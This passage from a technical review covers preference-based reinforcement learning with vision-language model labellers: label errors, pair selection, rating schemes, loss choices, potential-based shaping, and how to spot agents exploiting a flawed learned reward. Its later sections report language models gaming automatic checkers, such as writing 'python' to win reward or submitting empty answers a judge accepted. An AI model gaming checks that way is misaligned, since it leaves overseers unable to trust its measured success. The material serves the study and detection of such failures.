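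The reward model could also learn to reward the wrong features even when the labels are correct. The imagined segment always wins, so any feature found only in imagined segments, such as a perfectly straight path, predicts the label. If the language model wrote both the good and the bad segment in a pair, such features would be less useful for predicting the label.

### Choosing pairs that the labeller can rank

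Another approach is to avoid near-equal pairs. CLARIFY does this with a network that turns each segment into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and places two segments far apart only if the labeller could rank them. If trained on this goal alone, the network can give all ambiguous segments the same embedding, because the goal ignores which segment won.

Mu and colleagues therefore added a second training goal that uses the winners. It takes two clear comparisons at a time. If A beat B and C beat D, training favours embeddings in which

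$$d(A,C) + d(B,D) < d(A,D) + d(C,B)$$

where d is the distance between two embeddings. Good segments gather in one region and bad ones in another, with a gradual transition between them.

Among the pairs at promising distances, the program selects those on which several reward models disagree most. Mu and colleagues compared this with OPRL, which selects by disagreement alone. The table shows the share of selected pairs that a scripted teacher could rank.

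| Task | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 32% |
| Hammering | 63% | 13% |
| Sweeping into a hole | 69% | 26% |
| Walking on two legs | 47% | 16% |

The scripted teacher skipped a pair when the difference in reward was below a threshold. Mu and colleagues also ran a small test with people, who gave 100 labels per run on the walking task. The participants could choose a winner in 63% of CLARIFY's pairs and 53% of OPRL's. When they chose, they agreed with the hidden reward 87% of the time for CLARIFY's pairs and 67% for OPRL's.

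The CLARIFY paper did not test the method with a language model, which may find different pairs difficult, especially if it sees only images. If the model rarely declares a tie, the network could learn which pairs to avoid from contradictions in the double-check. Each pair that RL-SaLLM-F discards is an example of two segments that GPT-4o-mini could not reliably rank.

Choosing only the clearest pairs made results worse, though, when Mu and colleagues tried it. Success at turning the dial fell from 78% to 61%, and at sweeping from 68% to 49%. They suspect that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another, so the reward model kept learning the same thing.

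### Why informative pairs can be hard to answer

Many systems choose pairs that should teach the reward model the most. A common rule is to pick pairs where the model predicts that each segment has a roughly 50% chance of winning. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DUO* that the model may make this prediction because it doesn't know enough about the segments, in which case a label is useful, or because the segments are equally good, in which case a label adds little information.

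DUO uses several reward models to separate the two cases. It measures the range from their lowest prediction to their highest, as in this made-up example.

| Pair | Three predictions that the first segment wins | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and equally good | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A rule based on the average treats the two pairs alike, while DUO chooses the second. DUO also groups similar pairs and picks one from each group, so that a batch does not repeat a question. With equal numbers of labels, DUO's agents outperformed those of earlier methods on a range of movement and manipulation tasks, and the method still worked when scripted teachers made mistakes.

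However, an unfamiliar pair can still be a tie. Disagreement among reward models means that a label for the pair could improve them, but not that the labeller can tell which option is better. Mu and colleagues compared four methods, and OPRL, which selects pairs by disagreement, found the fewest clear pairs on every task. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of rule for their traffic agent. They sent GPT-4.1-nano the 20% of candidate pairs with the most disagreement, which may be another reason it so often picked neither option.

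A label can also be informative about the wrong part of the task. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested PEBBLE on a simple navigation task and mapped the segments it selected. Many came from areas that the current policy no longer visited. Labels on these segments may improve the reward model overall but do little to help the agent with its next steps.

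Their solution, QPA, draws pairs at random from only the most recent attempts, usually the last ten. On six simulated movement tasks, QPA's agents did substantially better than PEBBLE's with the same number of labels. QPA also trains the policy more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones, so not all of the gain came from choosing recent pairs. But when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole replay buffer instead, performance dropped. DUO also selects pairs relevant to the current policy, but it can use an old attempt if the current policy would probably take the same actions.

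Hu and colleagues used a scripted teacher, which can rank two recent segments even if they differ only slightly. A language model often cannot, so choosing recent pairs could make its labels more relevant but less accurate. A possible compromise is to pair a recent segment with an older one that is clearly worse, or with an imagined one that is clearly better. The recent segment then shows what the agent does now, and the difference is large enough to judge. These studies did not test that combination with a language model.

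### Rating segments one at a time

ERL-VLM replaces pairwise comparisons with ratings of single segments. Luu and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each segment and then rate it, for example as "bad", "average" or "good". Two equally bad segments can both be rated "bad", so Gemini does not have to pick one as better. Showing one segment per prompt also removes the position bias that the order of a pair can cause.

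The reward model learns to predict the ratings. For each training batch, the program rescales the segments' total predicted rewards to run from 0 to 1, then divides this range into one interval per rating. If R is a segment's rescaled total and the interval for rating i runs from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁, the predicted probability of that rating is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-(R-b_j)(R-b_{j+1})}}$$

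The exponent is positive only when R lies inside the interval, so that interval's rating is the most probable. The program sets the boundaries so that each interval contains as many segments as there are ratings of that kind.

Luu and colleagues compared ERL-VLM with RL-VLM-F, using the same Gemini model and the same number of queries. On the simulated robot arm, the two did about equally well at opening a drawer, and ERL-VLM did better at sweeping a cube into a hole and moving a football into a goal. RL-VLM-F did worse on the football task in their rerun than originally reported, which may exaggerate ERL-VLM's advantage on that task.

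The gap was much larger in ALFRED, a simulated household where an agent follows instructions such as "Pick up the bread." With 1,500 queries across 20 tasks, or 75 per task, RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing, while ERL-VLM learned to complete tasks of all four types. Some of ERL-VLM's advantage may come from having more labels per query, because its ALFRED prompt has Gemini rate every action in a segment. One reply can contain a dozen ratings, while a comparison gives only one label.

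Ratings are also less useful early in training, when most segments are rated "bad" and the reward model gets no information about which of them are less bad. If every segment in a batch has the same rating, the program also has no sensible place to put the boundaries between ratings, and the reward model may then predict "bad" for everything.

Luu and colleagues argue that a rating carries more information than a preference, but whether it does depends on how evenly the labeller uses the scale. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely.

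| Labels | Most information per label |
|---|---|
| Two-way preference, each answer equally common | 1 bit |
| Three ratings, each equally common | 1.58 bits |
| 90% bad, 8% average, 2% good | 0.54 bits |

ERL-VLM deals with the imbalance by including every available rating in each training batch and giving rare ratings more weight. This helped most with sweeping and opening the drawer. These changes make better use of the few good examples but cannot create more of them.

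Rating segments on four levels gave worse results than using two or three on both tasks tested, although a finer scale might be expected to help by separating bad segments from very bad ones. Two levels worked best for sweeping, where the cube is either in the hole or not, and three for the drawer, which can be partly open.

Gemini's ratings also changed between identical queries, even at temperature 0. Luu and colleagues had it rate successful attempts at each task ten times and checked the ratings against whether the task was complete at that moment. It was right 90% of the time for sweeping, but 65% for the drawer and 67% for football. These figures varied by about four points between repetitions, so they consider the inconsistency minor. But about a third of the drawer and football ratings were still wrong in each repetition.

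With only two rating levels, Gemini sometimes labelled a fully open drawer "bad". Luu and colleagues recommend checking the ratings on a recorded attempt before choosing the number of levels for a new task. The progress in that attempt should already be known, because a labeller can give the same wrong rating every time.

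## Training a reward on labels that are still wrong

Double-checks, votes and clearer questions all leave some wrong labels in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's double-checked labels for the button task were wrong 28% of the time. Yet RL-SaLLM-F's agents, with help from the imagined segments, did better at pressing the button than agents trained on a scripted teacher's labels. The harm from wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabeled and how the program uses the scores it learns from the labels.

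### Random errors and repeated errors

Suppose a reward model's only input is how far a drawer is open. The drawer can be closed, half open or fully open, and the training data contains equal numbers of the three possible comparisons. Two labellers are each right 70% of the time. One is equally likely to make a mistake on any comparison. The other is nearly always right about closed drawers but usually prefers a half-open drawer to a fully open one, much as Gemini sometimes rated a fully open drawer "bad". The table gives the scores that minimise cross-entropy loss for each labeller, with the score for a closed drawer set to 0.

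| | Random errors | Repeated error |
|---|---|---|
| Right on closed against half open | 70% | 95% |
| Right on closed against fully open | 70% | 95% |
| Right on half open against fully open | 70% | 20% |
| **Score of a half-open drawer** | 0.58 | 3.72 |
| **Score of a fully open drawer** | 1.15 | 2.49 |

Random errors leave the scores in the right order, so the agent still learns to open the drawer fully. With the repeated error, the agent scores highest by stopping halfway, because holding the drawer there for 100 steps earns 372 points, compared with 249 for a fully open drawer. Ten times as many labels would make both sets of scores more precise without changing either order.

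When labels contain random errors, training needs more of them. By the earlier measure of signal, (2p − 1)², about six labels with 70% accuracy match one perfect label. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward models on 300,000 comparisons, with random errors in 33.6% of the labels. Results improved with more data along the same kind of curve as with perfect labels, but the fit was slightly less tight, probably because the errors need more comparisons to average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80% on one benchmark with a quarter of its training labels replaced by random ones, 76% with half replaced, and 72% with three quarters replaced.

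More data does not remove a repeated error, even a small one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias that moves a preference from 50% to 53%. The reward model then scores one of two equally good options higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. An agent that can stay in the favoured state for 500 steps collects this extra reward at each step, for a total of 60 points.

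Position bias is a special case because shuffling the order of each pair turns it into random error. Ovis2, the labeller for the robot-arm tasks in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons. When the order is random, this bias favours no particular drawer position. It makes the labels much less informative, but it does not train the reward model towards a wrong goal.

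### What 70% accuracy is worth

Luu and colleagues tested labels of about this quality, using three frames per segment. They had 2,500 recorded attempts at each robot-arm task, about half of them successful, and Gemini compared 10,000 pairs of segments. Their system, PLARE, trains the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. It replaces the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gives to a segment's actions, so training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely. The table compares PLARE's success rates with those of a policy that imitates every recording and a policy trained on correct labels.

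| Task | Label accuracy | Imitation | Gemini's labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 70% | 61.5% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweeping into a hole | 69% | 49.3% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Sliding a plate | 81% | 39.1% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Opening a door | 70% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 85.0% |

On average, Gemini's labels raised success from 52% to 70%, about two thirds of the improvement that correct labels brought. The drawer, sweeping and door labels were almost equally accurate, but their errors lowered success by 2, 19 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Label accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how good the policy will be.

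This test is also easier than the usual loop. PLARE's policy learns only from recordings, so it cannot explore and find states that the labeller overrates. Luu and colleagues also picked the best training setting for each task, which makes Gemini's labels look slightly better than they are.

Other results are less encouraging. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that reward learning with the Bradley-Terry formula gets worse once more than 10% of labels are wrong, and reports that existing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on some datasets as the error rate rose to 20%. B-Pref also found that having 10% of labels wrong often hurt performance. These results are consistent with those of Luu and colleagues, whose policies also lost performance to wrong labels on three of the four tasks, although the loss on the drawer task was small.

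### Which errors do the most harm

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, held the number of wrong labels fixed and varied which pairs had them. A scripted teacher compared segments from three simulated robots, and the researchers then flipped the labels on chosen pairs. They trained the agents with RIME, which discards or reverses labels that are unlikely under its reward model. ROVED's filter works similarly. These are the average returns over five runs with 30% of labels wrong.

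| Pairs with wrong labels | Two-legged walker | Running cheetah | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the reward model scored almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs chosen by both measures | 369 | 295 | 156 |

The most harmful kind of error differed between robots. Results also varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. On the cheetah, though, errors on pairs with almost equal scores did severe damage. This makes sense because RIME detects a wrong label by checking whether it conflicts with the reward model's prediction. When the prediction is close to 50%, neither label conflicts with it, so the wrong label stays in the data.

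RIME often did no better than methods without a filter. On the cheetah task, at least one of three such methods beat it in 94% of the conditions. SURF, which uses its own reward model to create extra labels, was often the worst of the four methods, perhaps because the reward model's mistakes carried over into the new labels.

Li and colleagues also used real vision-language models as labellers. The smallest, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, got 46% of its labels wrong on the pole-balancing task, yet the agent reached a return of −201. With random errors at the same rate, the agent reached only −2,237. Most of the labeller's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, so the reward model could still learn that an upright pole is better than a fallen one. A wrong label on an ambiguous comparison does less harm than one on a clear comparison, because the two scores should be close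 anyway.

The larger models showed the opposite pattern. The 32-billion-parameter version was wrong on only 7% of pairs, but its agent's return was −158, compared with −22 for an agent trained with random errors at the same rate. The larger models had only one run each, so this could be chance, or their few mistakes may have fallen on pairs that mattered. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal, the three models were wrong on 30% to 46% of pairs and none of the agents learned to score.

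Research on language models helps explain when an agent will exploit a repeated error. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of training in which an automatic checker marks each answer, and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a Qwen model trained with the checker's verdict reversed on 40% of the questions still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, close to the 76% it reached with a perfect checker. However, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

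*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built deliberately faulty checkers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write it, and its accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the checker rewarded the word only half the time, the model did not exploit it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how often the model used the word before training and how much reward it gained from using it.

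Similarly, an agent with a learned reward has to come across an overrated state by chance, and that state has to score higher than the correct alternative. The half-open drawer meets both conditions. Every agent that opens the drawer fully passes through the half-open state.

### Limiting the pull of a wrong label

With cross-entropy loss, the labels that most contradict the reward model have the strongest effect. *Mean absolute error* (MAE) removes this imbalance. If P is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled winner, the two losses for one pair are

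$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\ln P \qquad\qquad L_{\text{MAE}} = 1 - P$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to each segment's total has magnitude 1 − P for cross-entropy and P(1 − P) for MAE. The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, in which the first segment really is better and the reward model already favours it.

| Lead of the first segment | Label | Cross-entropy push | MAE push |
|---|---|---|---|
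| 1 point | Right | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 1 point | Wrong | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 4 points | Right | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 points | Wrong | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Under MAE, a right and a wrong label on the same pair shift the model equally in opposite directions, so the model learns whichever label is more common. The drawback is that a right label has little effect when the model is confidently wrong.

MAE can correct for wrong labels on a pair only when most of the labels are right. If 70% are right, and P now stands for the probability given to the truly better segment, the average MAE loss is 0.7(1 − P) + 0.3P, or 0.7 − 0.4P. This is lowest at P = 1, so the reward model becomes fully confident in the majority's choice, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at P = 0.7. If 80% of the labels are wrong, MAE makes the reward model fully confident in the wrong answer. For an exact tie with evenly split labels, the average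 loss is 0.5 whatever the reward model predicts, so the labels no longer pull the two scores together.

MAE should therefore help with scattered mistakes but not with repeated ones or with ties, and the experiments fit this. Luu and colleagues used it in ERL-VLM, their system for rating single segments, where it improved results more than any of their other changes. It helped only slightly in RL-VLM-F, which compares pairs, and they suspect this is because ambiguous queries are a bigger problem there than noisy labels. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, MAE did no better than cross-entropy on any of four tasks. The paper suggests this may be because Ovis2 prefers the second image, which gives similar pairs opposite labels that mostly cancel under cross-entropy too.

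Label smoothing, a milder remedy, moves a fixed part of each label's weight to the other answers. Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Label smoothing did not help ERL-VLM on the drawer task. Luu and colleagues think this is because nobody knows in advance what share of a vision-language model's labels is wrong.

### Dropping ties and adding dropout

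PLARE's training formula can include a tie as y = 0.5. When Luu and colleagues left ties out instead, the success rate rose from 80.0% to 82.1% on the drawer task, from 62.0% to 65.5% on sweeping, from 51.1% to 56.3% on the plate task and from 69.5% to 70.9% on the door task. The gain was largest on the plate task, where Gemini had labeled the most comparisons as ties. The other three gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

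They also tried *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. This makes it harder for the network to memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones.

| Share switched off | Drawer | Sweeping | Plate | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.0% | 63.0% | 54.5% | 67.2% |
| 25% | 82.1% | 65.5% | 56.3% | 70.9% |
| 40% | 84.9% | 63.1% | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 79.5% | 64.0% | 54.0% | 62.2% |

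Luu and colleagues suggest that the best dropout rate depends on how noisy the labels are. Yet 40% was best both for the plate task, which had the most accurate labels, and for the drawer task, whose labels were as poor as the door's. They did not repeat the test with correct labels, so dropout may simply have helped the policy generalise. A researcher has to tune the rate for each task, which requires a trustworthy measure of success.

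### Potential-based shaping

All these methods are meant to make the learned reward more accurate. *Potential-based shaping* instead limits the effect of its errors. It requires a true task reward, which can be as sparse as 1 point for an open drawer and 0 for everything else. The learned score only helps guide the agent towards that reward.

The method gives each state s a *potential* Φ(s), an estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

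$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, the number slightly below 1 by which future rewards shrink at each step. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this addition never changes which policies are best. The proof is short. Over three steps, the discounted additions are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi_2 - \gamma\Phi_1\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi_3 - \gamma^2\Phi_2\big) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

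Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Over any number of steps T, this leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the policies keep the same ranking.

Here is a path with γ = 0.9, in which the attempt ends when the drawer is fully open.

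| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping | Task reward | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the handle | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Pull halfway | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Open fully | 0.6 | 0 | −0.60 | 1 | 0.324 |

The total is 0.61, which is the return without shaping, 0.81, minus the starting potential of 0.2. If wrong labels lower the potential for grasping the handle from 0.4 to 0.1, the shaping for the first two steps becomes −0.11 and 0.44. Grasping then looks like a mistake at first, but the total is still 0.61. If the agent wastes two steps on the way, its return falls by 0.15 with or without shaping.

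The final potential has to be 0 because the agent could otherwise get a higher return by ending an attempt early. Suppose success takes ten steps, but the agent can fail after one step in a state with a potential of 0.9. If the program kept that potential, failing would add 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the return. Succeeding would add at most 0.70, with 0.39 from the discounted task reward and up to 0.31 from the final potential.

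### Shaping with a vision-language model's labels

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* presents VLM-PBRS, which trains a network on a small model's image comparisons and uses its output as the potential. The network keeps learning during training, which is allowed because the guarantee also holds for potentials that change over time. VLM-PBRS scales the output to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by 0.9. This keeps the potential below the task reward of 1, so reaching the goal always brings a positive reward.

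The scores from the repeated error in the drawer example show the difference this makes. The table gives the agent's reward for each step it holds the drawer still, with γ = 0.99 and a task reward of 1 for each step the drawer is fully open.

| Use of the learned score | Half open | Fully open |
|---|---|---|
| As the only reward | 3.72 | 2.49 |
| Added to the task reward | 3.72 | 3.49 |
| As a potential, with the task reward | −0.01 | 0.99 |

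Adding the score directly to a true reward does not fix the error here, because the half-open drawer still gets more reward than the fully open one. Using the same score as a potential gives the fully open drawer a much higher reward than the half-open one.

The experiments compared VLM-PBRS with RL-VLM-F, whose learned score the researchers added directly to the same sparse reward. Both methods sped up learning on a window task and a microwave task. On the button, a stove knob and a light switch, the directly added score interfered with learning, while VLM-PBRS still did better than the sparse reward alone. The labels for the knob were about 70% accurate in a separate test, so a directly added score can interfere with learning even at that accuracy. On the button task, agents trained with VLM-PBRS learned faster than agents with a hand-written reward, although only 59% of Ovis2's labels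 were right.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, the researchers replaced the language model with a program that flipped a set share of correct labels. They trained 20 agents at each accuracy level to open a door. Agents learned clearly faster when accuracy was 60% or higher. Below 50%, they tended to do worse than the sparse baseline early on, because the potential led them away from the goal. They later recovered, and even agents whose labels were all wrong learned the task and eventually did better than the baseline. The researchers suggest that a misleading potential may still make an agent explore more.

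That last result may not generalize, since it comes from one task in which the agent could still find the goal by exploring. The guarantee covers which policies are best but not how long the agent takes to find them. In a task where success is very rare, a potential that points the wrong way could keep the agent from reaching the goal before the training budget runs out. In the cluttered kitchen, learning was slower and less reliable even with the better labels.

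### Score differences without a task reward

MAPL's agents and the grid-world agents of Lin and colleagues are also rewarded for the change in a score, but they receive no other reward. This resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee. With no task reward, if the potential of the final state were 0, every policy would have the same return, −Φ(s₀), and the agent would have nothing to learn.

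Lin and colleagues leave out the discount factor when they take the difference between successive scores, and they do not set the final score to 0. The undiscounted rewards then add up to the last score minus the first, so the agent does best by finishing in the state with the highest score. The learned scores therefore still define the goal, and if the labels rank a half-open drawer highest, it does best to leave the drawer half open. In most of their tests, they also subtracted a small penalty at each step to prevent reward hacking, though the size of the penalty mattered less than when the score itself was the reward.

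The choice therefore depends on whether anything can reliably detect success. A switch on the drawer or a program that reads the simulator is enough for potential-based shaping. There may be no such detector for a neatly folded shirt or a natural-looking walk, in which case the agent is trained on repeated errors in the labels as if they were part of the task.

### Signs that an agent is exploiting label errors

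The clearest warning sign is a learned reward that keeps rising while real success stalls or falls. If both stay low, the agent has more likely failed to learn the reward. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a measure of success that does not come from the labeller, such as sensor readings or a person's judgement of some attempts. A fall from 80% to 60% success over 20 attempts could easily be chance, so it is worth running more attempts before changing the reward.

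Success can rise for a long time before it falls. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* reports this pattern when ROVED's embedding model is prevented from learning from the stronger labeller's corrections. The reward's errors had not yet affected success during the early gains, so those gains were not evidence that the reward was sound.

Exploitation can also develop suddenly. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the language model had learned to submit empty answers that its judge accepted. This behavior became fixed within about 170 training steps. The equivalent for a robot would be a run in which nearly every attempt ends in the same odd pose. Half of the runs did not collapse, so a single run without a collapse is weak evidence that the labels are safe.

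The labeller's accuracy can change as well. In another study from the survey, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. A reference set from early training would not reveal such a decline, so it needs new pairs from the current policy. The most useful pairs include the recent segments with the highest learned reward, because those segments will contain any state the agent has learned to exploit.
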